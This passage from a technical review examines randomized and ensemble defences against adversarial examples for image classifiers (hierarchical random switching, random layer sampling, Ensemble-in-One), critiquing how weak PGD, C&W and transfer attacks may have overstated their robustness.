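The targeted attack succeeded against HRS on 51.1% of images, but HRS may also have misclassified some of the other 48.9%, giving them a label that was neither the true one nor the attacker's. The figure therefore can't be compared with the robust accuracies on RobustBench, which come from attacks that succeed with any wrong label. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) also note, about another defence, that resisting only targeted attacks is weaker than resisting untargeted ones. They reduced that defence's accuracy under targeted attack on ImageNet from the published 27.9% to 0.6% by running ordinary PGD for more steps.

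The step size is a more serious problem. The HRS team report a step size of 0.1, and Wang's code has the same default, listed next to a limit of 8/255, or 0.031. Because they are listed together, both values appear to be on a colour scale from 0 to 1. If so, each step is more than three times the limit. Carlini and colleagues mention a step of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.004, as typical for this limit.

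PGD may move a colour value by up to 0.031 in either direction, a range about 0.063 wide. A step of 0.1 overshoots that range from any starting point, so the value always ends up at one edge, and the sign of the latest gradient determines which one. Earlier steps therefore affect the final image only by changing the point at which the attack computes the last gradient. Against a switching network, that gradient comes from the last path drawn, so the attack can't gradually build up a perturbation that works on many paths, as the iterated attack of Adam and colleagues could.

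This could also explain part of HRS's lead. Defences that add noise or drop units use one set of weights, so gradients from different draws tend to be similar, as the single peaks in the Block Switching plots suggest, and the last draw is nearly as good as any other. HRS has separately trained first blocks, so keeping only the last draw would weaken an attack most against HRS. No published experiment seems to test this explanation, and it would not hold if the code rescales the step before applying it.

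EOT reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With ten draws per step, the last gradient averages over about six or seven of the ten first-block channels in the 10×10 version, and over eight or nine of the thirty in the 30×30 version. An attacker could do better by computing the exact average over all 900 paths in the 30×30 version, which would take little more computation per step than running thirty networks. Each first-block channel needs to run only once for a given image, because all the second-block channels can use its output, and the second block is small. These networks are also tiny by current standards.

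Attacks were often poorly tuned at the time. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified badly chosen attack settings as a frequent cause of inflated results and designed a version of PGD that avoids the step-size problem. They retested more than 50 published models with a set of attacks that included this version. In all cases but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 points.

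The HRS team argue that they ruled out gradient masking. Their argument has some support, since every path is an ordinary network with exact gradients, the attacks include one that averages over the randomness, and the same attacks defeated the other random defences. But a well-behaved gradient helps only an attacker who uses it well, and taking steps that overshoot the whole permitted range uses it poorly. An attack that defeats other defences may still be much weaker than the strongest one possible against HRS.

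Carlini and colleagues published their checklist six months before the HRS paper appeared. They recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack has converged, varying the step size, running both targeted and untargeted attacks, and trying transfer attacks and gradient-free attacks. Gradient-free attacks would have shown little here, since Carlini and colleagues concede that they work badly on random models. They also warn against relying on a huge number of random choices. Wang's code offers FGSM, PGD and CW-PGD, all of which use gradients.

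A single success rate also doesn't show how much an attacker gains by trying again. HRS draws a new path for every query, so an image that failed once may succeed the next time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) calls this the Nag Factor and treats it as a weakness peculiar to random defences. If each PGD image had a 51.1% chance of fooling HRS on every query, at least one of three attempts would succeed 88% of the time. If instead about half the images always worked and the rest never did, repetition would gain nothing. The published average fits either case, and the true behaviour probably lies between them.

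Finally, the base network is small and inaccurate, even for its time. Its accuracy of 79.17% is well below the 94.78% of the undefended network on RobustBench. Larger networks have more layers to divide into blocks, but it is unknown whether their later blocks would work as easily with ten or thirty different first blocks.

### Adversarial reprogramming

The team also tested HRS against adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker makes someone else's model perform a different task. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, give the example of a model that recognizes everyday objects. The attacker surrounds each medical image with the same learned frame of pixels and reads certain object labels as diagnoses.

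In the HRS experiment, the attacker tried to make a CIFAR-10 classifier classify handwritten digits by training a transformation of the digit images. Accuracy on the digits measures the attacker's success, so lower accuracy means a better defence. HRS made the reprogramming less effective, whereas *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018) had found that adversarial training reduced the attack's success only slightly.

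The test avoids one weakness of the others. The attacker trains the transformation over many batches of images, and if the switcher stays on, each batch passes through newly drawn paths. Small adjustments can therefore accumulate across paths, much as they do under EOT. However, the difficulty of learning one transformation for thousands of images and all paths is weak evidence that a single image is hard to alter.

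Zheng and colleagues describe HRS as the only earlier defence against reprogramming and note that its designers tested it only against white-box attacks. An attacker who wants free use of an online service usually sees only the service's answers. But a defence that stops a well-run white-box attack should also stop this weaker attacker, so their objection matters mainly if the white-box test was too weak.

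### Later work on the method

*AdvMS*, by an overlapping team, combines random switching with adversarial training. It returns to switching between complete networks, each trained adversarially from different starting weights. With five networks, the success rate of PGD at 8/255 fell from 100% to about 25%, and accuracy on ordinary images dropped by less than 3 points. Adversarial training alone lowered accuracy by 15 points for the same protection. Adding a second network brought a large improvement, and each further network added less. Switching without adversarial training was less effective against PGD and CW-PGD, the two stronger attacks tested.

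In September 2019 Wang invited other researchers to attack HRS, and in March 2021 he released two trained CIFAR-10 models. No independent attack on HRS itself appears to have followed, so the 51.1% and 54.5% are still the designers' own figures. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that PGD can greatly overstate the robustness of systems that switch between networks, and introduced an attack designed for them. An attack on HRS that took smaller steps and averaged exactly over the paths would probably succeed more often.

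## Random layer sampling (2020): many predictors from two sub-models

Random layer sampling swaps individual layers instead of large blocks and averages the outputs of several paths for each answer. Lee and colleagues, most of them at the South Korean university KAIST, presented it at the British Machine Vision Conference in September 2020. They wanted the robustness of an ensemble without storing many models or using adversarial training, which they considered impractical for large datasets. Their experiments use only two sub-models, whereas the main HRS systems stored ten to thirty versions of each block.

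### Training in groups of three paths

For each layer, the method draws one of the M sub-models at random, with a set probability for each. Let r_l(m) be 1 if layer l comes from sub-model m and 0 otherwise. The path's weights in that layer are then

w_l = Σ_m r_l(m) · W_l(m)

where W_l(m) stands for the weights of layer l in sub-model m. Exactly one r_l(m) is 1, so a path always uses one trained version of a layer and never a blend of several.

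The two sub-models start from different random weights. Each training step draws K paths (three in the experiments), averages their predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error of that average. Lee and colleagues call this group optimization. All layers train at once, so each receives input from earlier layers that are still changing, whereas HRS froze each block before training the next. If each path is equally likely to take a given layer from either sub-model, all three paths use the same version of that layer a quarter of the time, and the other version gets no training signal from that step.

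Training on CIFAR-10 takes 150 passes through the data and uses no adversarial examples. To classify an image, the system draws N = 10 new paths and averages their predictions. It stores two networks but needs about ten times the computation of a single network.

### The error-ambiguity identity

The argument for group training rests on an identity from the mid-1990s. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for ensembles that predict a number. If path k outputs f_k, the average of the K outputs is F and the correct value is y, then

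(F − y)² = (1/K) Σ_k (f_k − y)² − (1/K) Σ_k (f_k − F)²

The error of the average equals the average error of the paths minus a term that Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity, which measures how far the outputs f_k spread around their average F. This follows from writing f_k − y as (f_k − F) + (F − y), squaring it and averaging over the paths. The cross term disappears because the deviations f_k − F add up to zero.

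Since the ambiguity is never negative, the error of the averaged output can't exceed the average error of the members. The two errors are equal when all members give the same output. Krogh and Vedelsby remark that a million identical networks contain no more information than one.

Lee and colleagues conclude that minimizing the left side of the identity guarantees diversity, but this does not follow. Suppose that two paths estimate the probability of the correct class, so that the target is 1:

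| Outputs of the two paths | Average | Error of the average | Average error | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 and 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The error of the average is 0.09 whether the paths agree on 0.7 or differ by as much as 0.6. Disagreement raises the ambiguity and the paths' average error by the same amount, so training on the average gains nothing from it. With probabilities, the error reaches zero only if every path gives the correct class a probability of 1, so if the system fits its training images perfectly, the paths agree on all of them.

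Drawing the group at random even creates some pressure towards agreement. This again is simple arithmetic, not a published result. For a given image, let μ be the mean output of all M^L paths and v the variance of their outputs. If the K paths in a group are independent draws, the expected error of their average is

(μ − y)² + v/K

Training one path at a time penalizes the full variance v, while training in groups of three penalizes a third of it. Group training therefore still discourages disagreement between paths, but less strongly. Lee and colleagues give no results for paths trained one at a time, so the practical effect of grouping is unknown.

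Training networks on their averaged prediction can also lower accuracy. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) trained two ImageNet ensembles for each of eight kinds of network, one with its networks trained separately and one trained on the averaged prediction. Separate training did better for all eight kinds. Five ResNet-18s reached 68.10% accuracy when trained separately and 62.74% when trained together.

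Jeffares and colleagues attribute the loss to what they call learner collusion, in which members shift their outputs in opposite directions. This inflates the ambiguity but leaves the average unchanged. To test this explanation, they trained ensembles to predict numbers from four tabular datasets. Subtracting a constant offset from each member's outputs, without changing the ensemble's predictions, typically removed about half of the ambiguity in the jointly trained ensembles. These ensembles also became much worse when some members were missing, because the missing members no longer cancelled the others' errors.

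Random layer sampling probably suffers less from this problem, since a path is rarely grouped with the same other paths twice. If a layer's two versions shift the output by +1 and −1, three paths split between them two to one or three to none, so the shifts never cancel completely. The remaining squared error is 1/9 or 1 and averages 1/3, which matches the formula v/K. Training would therefore tend to reduce such shifts. Accuracy on unaltered images also shows no sign of the losses that Jeffares and colleagues found.

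### Results against a single network

Lee and colleagues compared the average of ten paths with one ordinary ResNet-50. They used FGSM, PGD, C&W and two other attacks, DeepFool and EAD. DeepFool treats the classifier as nearly linear and looks for a small change that crosses into another class. EAD is a variant of C&W that also penalizes the sum of the absolute changes. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the attack limits on the paper's colour scale of −1 to 1.

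| Attack | Setting | Single ResNet-50 | Random layer sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| FGSM | limit 0.01 | 45.4% | 65.1% |
| FGSM | limit 0.02 | 35.6% | 48.1% |
| PGD, 10 steps | limit 0.01 | 36.4% | 70.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | limit 0.02 | 12.0% | 39.2% |
| DeepFool | – | 0.4% | 84.9% |
| C&W | c = 0.01 | 41.7% | 91.7% |
| C&W | c = 0.1 | 16.4% | 87.9% |
| EAD | c = 0.01 | 26.2% | 79.0% |
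| EAD | c = 0.1 | 10.8% | 47.6% |

Accuracy also rose with VGG-16, an older classifier with 16 layers, from 92.1% to 93.7% on unaltered images and from 37.4% to 58.9% under PGD at a limit of 0.02. With ResNet-50, accuracy under PGD rose from 35.3% to 68.5% on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) at a limit of 0.02, and from 30.8% to 62.5% on handwritten digits (MNIST) at 0.1.

The gain of 1.6 points on unaltered CIFAR-10 images is about what an ordinary ensemble provides. Zhang, Dalca and Sabuncu (2019), in *Confidence Calibration for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Structured Dropout*, reached 93.7% with a single 50-layer network and 95.2% with an average of five trained separately. A fairer comparison for random layer sampling would be an average of two separately trained ResNet-50s, which needs the same storage and a fifth of the computation, but Lee and colleagues don't report that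 average's accuracy on unaltered images.

### How often the paths fail together

Lee and colleagues measured diversity with interrater agreement, κ, which is lower when fewer mistakes coincide. They compared ten random paths with three other defences. Random Self-Ensemble adds noise inside one network, and the defence they call stochastic dropout switches off random units. Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), trains the members of a fixed ensemble to disagree about the incorrect classes.

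| Dataset | Stochastic dropout | Random Self-Ensemble | ADP | Random layer sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| SVHN | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Random layer sampling has the lowest score on all three datasets, but its lead over ADP on CIFAR-10 is small (0.51 against 0.54). The 0.51 varied by about 0.018 between repeated draws of ten paths, and the 0.54 comes from a single ADP ensemble.

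A κ of 0.51 still means the paths often fail together. If each path is 95% accurate, a second path will also be wrong on about 53% of the images the first gets wrong, compared with 5% if their errors were independent. If the errors in the paths' probabilities also have a correlation of about 0.51, the formula for effective ensemble size implies that ten paths reduce the variance as much as 1.8 uncorrelated networks would.

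The comparison leaves out separately trained networks, so it doesn't show whether recombining layers reduces or increases diversity. Lee and colleagues took their measure, κ, from Zhang and colleagues, who found a κ of 0.586 for five separately trained networks on CIFAR-10. DropLayer, which randomly skips whole groups of layers in one network, had a κ of 0.512, practically the same as random layer sampling, but requires storing only one network. These comparisons are rough because the two papers used different architectures and numbers of ensemble members.

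In the same experiments, a lower κ did not always mean a better ensemble. DropLayer was more diverse than the five separate networks but less accurate (94.1% against 95.2%). κ also describes which images the members get wrong, and low agreement on ordinary images doesn't mean that an adversarial example built for one path will fail on another.

### Comparison with other defences

Lee and colleagues tested the same three defences on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.01 for FGSM and PGD and c = 0.01 for C&W and EAD:

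| Attack | No defence | ADP | Random Self-Ensemble | Stochastic dropout | Random layer sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.4% | 70.2% | 51.8% | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| PGD | 36.4% | 61.7% | 45.8% | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| DeepFool | 0.4% | 20.3% | 82.1% | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| C&W | 41.7% | 52.0% | 91.2% | 53.4% | 91.7% |
| EAD | 26.2% | 61.9% | 75.4% | 38.1% | 79.0% |

ADP is 5.1 points better under FGSM, but random layer sampling leads under the other four attacks. Its lead over Random Self-Ensemble is only half a point under C&W and 2.8 points under DeepFool. Both attacks look for a small change and are lenient tests of random defences.

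Two of the three competitors fail against better attacks. For stochastic dropout, Lee and colleagues cite the paper on stochastic activation pruning, the defence that did badly in the Block Switching experiments. Athalye and colleagues had already reduced that defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% by changing each colour value by at most 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, and to 0% with a limit of 0.031. They averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step and corrected a numerical fault in the gradient calculation.

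Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke ADP mainly by running standard attacks properly. Its designers had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.01, using PGD with ten steps, each a tenth of the limit. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%. Increasing the number of steps reduced it further, to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250. Three runs from different starting points brought it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, brought it to 0%.

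Lee and colleagues ran PGD with the same settings, ten steps of a tenth of the limit each. The HRS team's steps were probably too large, but these are too small. An attack that starts from the original image can move a colour value to the limit only if the gradient has the same sign at all ten steps. If it is positive seven times and negative three times, the value moves only 0.4 of the way. Lee and colleagues also used 1,000 iterations for both C&W and EAD, which Tramèr and colleagues consider low. They therefore ranked the defences using attacks that are known to overstate the robustness of at least one of them.

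### An attacker with only one path

Lee and colleagues describe their tests as white-box, but the attack uses only the weights of one random path, and the system then predicts with ten newly drawn paths. The tests therefore measure how well adversarial examples transfer between paths that share half their layers on average. By Athalye and colleagues' definition, a white-box attacker would have both sub-models and could draw any number of paths. The single ResNet-50 was tested on examples built from its own gradients, so part of the gap between 36.4% and 70.9% under PGD comes from comparing a direct attack with a transfer attack.

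They also tested ordinary ensembles of separately trained ResNet-50s, attacking one member and then averaging the outputs of all members. The table compares these ensembles with random layer sampling under the smaller attack settings.

| System | Networks or paths averaged | FGSM | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained networks | 3 | 50.2% | 53.7% | 46.7% |
| Separately trained networks | 5 | 51.1% | 55.2% | 47.6% |
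| Random layer sampling | 5 | 64.8% | 70.3% | 91.5% |
| Random layer sampling | 10 | 65.2% | 70.8% | 91.7% |
| Random layer sampling | 15 | 65.1% | 70.9% | 91.7% |

The ordinary ensembles are at a disadvantage because the attacked network contributes a third or a fifth of the average. Even so, the result is surprising, because attacks should transfer less easily between separately trained networks, which share no layers, than between paths that share half their layers. The C&W result is the oddest, because four unattacked networks would normally outweigh one that is only just wrong, yet the average of five was wrong on more than half of the images.

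Training with neighbouring layers that constantly changed may have made each layer less sensitive to small changes, which would be a real gain in robustness. But it may also have made the gradients of a single path less useful, so many adversarial examples may have failed even against the path they were built for. The accuracy of the attacked path on the examples built for it would help to separate these explanations, but Lee and colleagues don't report it.

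The accuracy of random layer sampling barely changes between 5 and 15 paths, which also has a drawback for the defender. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* points out that an average over random draws converges to a fixed expected prediction as the number of draws grows, and the same applies to random paths. Averaging makes the answers more reliable but removes some of the randomness that was supposed to protect the system. An attacker who averages over enough paths is then attacking nearly the same function that classifies the image.

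### Attacking several paths at once

Lee and colleagues did give the attacker more paths in one experiment:

| Attack | 1 path attacked | 5 paths | 10 paths | 15 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65.1% | 60.5% | 58.7% | 63.1% |
| PGD | 70.9% | 65.3% | 60.9% | 60.2% |
| C&W | 91.7% | 84.5% | 82.3% | 81.7% |

Accuracy under PGD fell by 10.7 points, with most of the drop occurring within the first ten paths. Lee and colleagues regard this as a small loss and argue that attacking every path is impossible. They are right, since there are about 10^15 paths, but EOT requires only a sample of them.

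The paper does not explain how the attack combined the paths or whether it drew new ones at each step. Drawing new ones can matter a great deal, as Athalye and colleagues showed with a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers tested it with an attack on a small, fixed set of random patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the original attack had overfitted its perturbations to the fixed set. When they optimized over the whole distribution of patterns with EOT, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

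The FGSM results suggest that something was wrong with the attack on several paths. Accuracy rose from 58.7% to 63.1% when the attack targeted 15 paths instead of 10, a difference unlikely to be due to chance on 10,000 test images. Lee and colleagues explain that a single step can hardly produce an example that fools more than ten paths. However, averaging the gradient over more paths should give a better estimate of the direction that harms the whole system, or at least not a noticeably worse one.

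### Signs that the attacks were too weak

At a limit of 0.01, one step of FGSM reduced accuracy to 65.1%, while ten steps of PGD reduced it only to 70.9%. A single-step attack outperforming an iterative one is the first item on Athalye and colleagues' list of suspicious behaviours. At 0.02, PGD was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 39.2%, compared with 48.1% under FGSM. PGD was also stronger against the single ResNet-50 at both limits.

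The reversal could have causes other than gradient masking, because this is a transfer test. PGD's repeated steps can fit the perturbation to the attacked path and make it less effective on others. FGSM also changes nearly every colour value by the full limit, while PGD's small steps in changing directions leave many values well short of it. The reversal is therefore good evidence that PGD was badly tuned for this system, but weaker evidence of gradient masking.

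C&W has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so it should fool an undefended network almost every time. In this test, however, the single ResNet-50 still had 41.7% accuracy at c = 0.01 and 16.4% at c = 0.1. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the attack normally searches for the best value of c, but Lee and colleagues fixed it in advance. Many of the images that random layer sampling classified correctly may therefore have had perturbations too weak to fool even an ordinary network.

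No reported experiment uses EOT with fresh paths at each step, and the absence of other warning signs of gradient obfuscation would not make up for that. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights and shows none of the five warning signs. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Under ordinary PGD, the noise raised accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the defence had made the network less robust.

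The perturbation limits are also small. They are 0.005 and 0.01 on the usual colour scale, about a sixth and a third of the standard 8/255. Athalye and colleagues put the accuracy of an adversarially trained network at over 70% with a limit of 0.015 on the same scale. Random layer sampling had 39.2% accuracy at 0.01, against an attacker who used one path.

There appears to be no independent replication of random layer sampling and no published attack on it. A proper test would not take much compute. Sampling ten new paths at each of 250 steps would require 2,500 gradient calculations per image, and ten draws per step were enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning.

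## Ensemble-in-One (2021-2023): training many paths and deploying one

Unlike hierarchical random switching and random layer sampling, Ensemble-in-One recombines layers only during training. The defender then deploys one path as an ordinary network and discards the remaining layers. Cai and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, described the method in a 2021 preprint and revised it for the AAAI conference in 2023. They wanted the robustness of a large ensemble while running only a single network.

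### Methods with separate members

The training procedure comes from work on ensembles whose members share no weights. To fool such an ensemble, an attack usually has to fool most of its members at once, so several methods try to stop adversarial examples from transferring between them. Cai and colleagues compare their system with three of these methods:

- **ADP**, already compared with random layer sampling, makes members disagree about the wrong classes. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, all members can still give the correct class the highest probability.
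- **GAL** penalizes members whose gradients point in similar directions. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, introduced it on the same reasoning that Adam and colleagues had tested with pairs of LeNets.
- **DVERGE**, also mentioned earlier, trains each member to resist attacks on the others. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, introduced it.

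Yang and colleagues trained three ResNet-20s with each method and attacked one member at a time, using PGD with a limit of 0.03, or about 8/255. Among ADP members, 60% to 70% of the adversarial examples that fooled the attacked member also fooled another. The rate was more than 80% between two of the three GAL members and 3% to 6% among DVERGE members. Larger DVERGE ensembles were less reliable. In one ensemble of five, 79% of the examples built on one member fooled a particular other member.

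### The training loop

Cai and colleagues replace each convolution layer of an ordinary network with M versions that have different weights. A gate opens one version at a time, each with probability 1/M. They call the result a random gated network. M is 2 by default, which gives the 2^19 paths counted earlier for ResNet-20. Training stores two sets of weights, but only one path is active at any moment, so the intermediate values take no more memory than those of a single network.

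The gated network first trains on ordinary images, with a new random path for each batch. The main training then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a layer l at random and draw three paths.
2. Take a source image and an unrelated target image. For each path, alter the source image slightly so that layer l responds to it much as it responds to the target.
3. Train each path to give the correct source label to the images altered against the other two paths.
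4. Add up the gradients from all three paths and update the weights once.

If x_s is the source image, x_t the target and f_i^l(z) the output of layer l in path i for an image z, then the second step looks for

x′_i = the image z within ε of x_s that minimizes ‖f_i^l(z) − f_i^l(x_t)‖²

Suppose the source image shows a dog and the target image a ship. The altered image still looks like a dog, but layer l of path i produces nearly the same output as it would for the ship, so the later layers tend to classify the image as a ship. The other two paths then train on this image with the label "dog". The search takes ten PGD steps with a limit of 0.07, more than twice the limit used in the later attacks. Yang and colleagues had found that a limit this large produced the lowest transfer in three-member ensembles.

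The three paths must differ from one another somewhere in their first l layers. If two of them had the same first l layers, they would produce the same altered image, and each would in effect train on its own weakness. With two versions per layer, at least two of the three paths must share the same first layer, and Cai and colleagues do not explain what the algorithm does when l = 1.

Ensemble-in-One adds up the gradients from the three paths because the paths share weights. Updating one path immediately would also change about half the layers in each of the other two before they had finished their training step.

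Sharing weights also changes what the paths learn. A DVERGE member trains only on images built against other members, so it can keep a weakness that the others do not have. Yang and colleagues regard this as the main difference from adversarial training, in which a network has to unlearn its own weaknesses. In a gated network, when path 2 trains on an image built against path 1, the update also changes the layers the two paths share, so path 1 partly unlearns its own weakness. This probably makes each path more robust by itself, but also makes the paths more alike.

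### One fixed network at prediction time

After training, Cai and colleagues set every gate at random, keep the layers on the resulting path and delete the rest. They can then train this path further on ordinary images, by default for five passes through the data at a low learning rate. This helps because normalization layers use running averages of the values they receive, which come from many paths during the main training but from only one in the extracted network. Training for fewer than about ten passes improved accuracy on ordinary images without reducing robustness.

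The 2021 preprint also considers deploying the whole gated network and choosing the gates at random for each input, as hierarchical random switching does, but this made accuracy fluctuate by one or two percentage points. The 2023 paper rules out randomness at prediction time to keep predictions stable and limit computation, and notes that attackers can partly get around such randomness with EOT.

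A fixed network is easier to evaluate than a random one. It always gives the same output for the same image, so an attacker has no random draws to average over, and ordinary PGD on the deployed weights is already a proper white-box attack. But because the ensemble exists only during training, the defender gives up the benefits of averaging several predictions.

### Results under transfer attacks

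Cai and colleagues concentrate on transfer attacks, which they consider more common because most attackers do not have the network's weights. Their CIFAR-10 test, taken from Yang and colleagues, is much stricter than the tests of random layer sampling. The altered images come from attacks on three ordinary ensembles of ResNet-20s, using PGD from three random starts and two attacks designed to transfer well. Each attack runs for 100 steps with each of two loss functions, which gives 30 altered versions of each image. An image counts as correct only if the defended network classifies all 30 versions correctly.

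In the preprint, a single extracted ResNet-20 had an accuracy of 64.1% at a limit of 0.03. An eight-member DVERGE ensemble had 63.6%, and a single network taken from it had 57.4%. The extracted ResNet-20 therefore did about as well as the whole DVERGE ensemble, with an eighth of the computation per prediction.

The 2023 paper reports 75.4% for ResNet-20 at nearly the same limit, with 88.3% accuracy on ordinary images. It does not explain the 11-point increase over the preprint. One possible cause is the extra training on ordinary images, which lasted 40 passes in the preprint but only five by default in the later paper. Too much of this training can reduce robustness.

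The next table gives the 2023 results on two harder datasets: CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Each cell gives the accuracy on ordinary images, then the accuracy under transfer attack at 8/255.

| Method | Networks run per prediction | CIFAR-100 (ResNet-20) | Tiny-ImageNet (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 67.1%, 0.7% | 50.3%, 4.3% |
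| Adversarial training, limit 0.03 | 1 | 49.6%, 42.4% | 31.0%, 28.4% |
| Adversarial training, limit 0.01 | 1 | 61.6%, 49.7% | 39.5%, 31.4% |
| Ensemble-in-One | 1 | 65.5%, 51.7% | 46.7%, 33.7% |
| GAL | 3 | 68.6%, 42.9% | 51.1%, 9.6% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 70.4%, 46.4% | 53.6%, 13.1% |
| Ensemble-in-One | 3 | 69.4%, 54.3% | 50.5%, 35.9% |

A single path beats three DVERGE members under attack on both collections, by more than 20 points on Tiny-ImageNet. Its lead over the better adversarially trained network is only 2.0 and 2.3 points. If these tests used the default sample of 1,000 images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so those leads could be due to chance. Its lead on ordinary images is clearer, at 3.9 and 7.2 points.

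That advantage also explains the lead under attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, the attack lowers the single path's accuracy by 13.0 points and that of the network adversarially trained at 0.03 by only 2.6. The path is still more accurate under attack because it starts nearly 16 points higher. These tests are also easier than the one on CIFAR-10, with ten altered versions of each CIFAR-100 image and five of each Tiny-ImageNet image.

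An attacker who knows the defence could train a similar system and use it to create adversarial examples. Yang and colleagues tried this against DVERGE, and the accuracy of an eight-member ensemble at a perturbation size of 0.03 fell from 65.0% to 32.0%. Cai and colleagues report no such test, so their figures apply only to attackers who work from other kinds of network.

### Results under white-box attack

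In the white-box test, PGD runs for 50 steps from five random starts, and the network has to withstand all five attempts. The table's figures for single networks come from the preprint, and those for whole ensembles come from Yang and colleagues. All the networks are ResNet-20s tested on CIFAR-10.

| System | Ordinary images | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.02 | Limit 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network from an eight-member DVERGE | 87.7% | 27.8% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
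| One Ensemble-in-One path | 89.0% | 52.4% | 18.0% | 3.4% |
| Eight-member DVERGE | 91.1% | 56.5% | 26.3% | 10.7% |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 77.2% | 69.1% | 59.2% | 48.2% |

At a limit of 0.01, the extracted path is nearly twice as accurate as the single DVERGE network. This fits the idea that sharing layers removes some of a path's own weaknesses. Cai and colleagues write that one path outperforms the full ensembles of earlier methods under both kinds of attack, but these white-box figures do not support that claim for the eight-member DVERGE ensemble.

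At the usual limit, an attacker who has the weights can make the path misclassify almost every image, while the adversarially trained networks still classify nearly half correctly. Cai and colleagues added adversarial training to Ensemble-in-One, but it did no better than DVERGE with the same addition. They suggest that learning robust features leaves a network little capacity for diverse weaknesses. *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which trains separate members, also relies on adversarial training. It gives extra weight to images on which the other members disagree. Three ResNet-20s trained this way reach 51.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 44.27% for DVERGE in the same tests.

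### Training time

Training a gated ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 took 10.9 hours. Ordinary training took half an hour, and adversarial training of one network took 4.2 hours. DVERGE took 13.5 hours for three members, 26.6 for five and 49.3 for eight.

Cai and colleagues describe the cost of DVERGE as growing with the square of the number of members, but the measured times grow more slowly. A rough count of the computation explains why. For each batch, every one of N members needs ten gradient steps to build its altered images and then trains on the images of the N − 1 others, which makes

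10N + N(N − 1)

passes through a network. That is 36 passes for three members and 136 for eight, a ratio of 3.8, and the measured times have a ratio of 3.7.

Ensemble-in-One with three paths per batch also needs 36 passes, and it trains in 10.9 hours, close to the 13.5 hours for a three-member DVERGE. It trains much faster than the eight-member ensemble because it trains three networks at a time instead of eight. The number of possible paths does not affect the training time.

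### Where the robustness comes from

The 2023 paper adds the parts of the method one at a time. These are the results for CIFAR-10 under transfer attack at 0.031:

| Training | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.2% | 0.0% |
| One network, on images altered against itself | 84.7% | 69.8% |
| Gated network, each path on images altered against itself | 87.3% | 70.3% |
| Gated network, each path on images altered against the others | 88.3% | 75.4% |

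Training one network on its own altered images, without recombining layers, brings robust accuracy to 69.8%. The gated network adds 0.5 points, well within the sampling error for 1,000 images. It helps more on ordinary images, where accuracy rises by 2.6 points (the paper gives 3.6). Cai and colleagues think that random gating prevents the network from overfitting to the altered images, much as dropout would.

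Training the paths on one another's images adds another 5.1 points. This is the best evidence that having several paths helps, but part of the gain could come from extra adversarial data rather than diversity. With three paths per batch, each path trains on two sets of altered images, whereas a path that trains on its own images would normally see one.

A comparison with DVERGE also suggests that learning from other networks is not the main source of robustness. A single network from a three-member DVERGE ensemble trains only on images altered against the other two, with the same limit of 0.07. Its accuracy under transfer attack was 49.6%, about 20 points below that of the single network that trained on its own images. The two figures come from different versions of the paper, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A more direct test would train two separate networks on each other's images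 and deploy one. This would need as much training storage as a gated network with M = 2, so any difference in robustness between the two would come from recombining the layers.

Adding many more paths did not reliably help either. In the preprint, Cai and colleagues duplicated 21 layers, including two on shortcut connections. Using three versions of each layer instead of two multiplied the number of paths by about 5,000, but the accuracy of an extracted path under transfer attack fell from 64.1% to 61.6%. They suggest that each path may have been trained too rarely.

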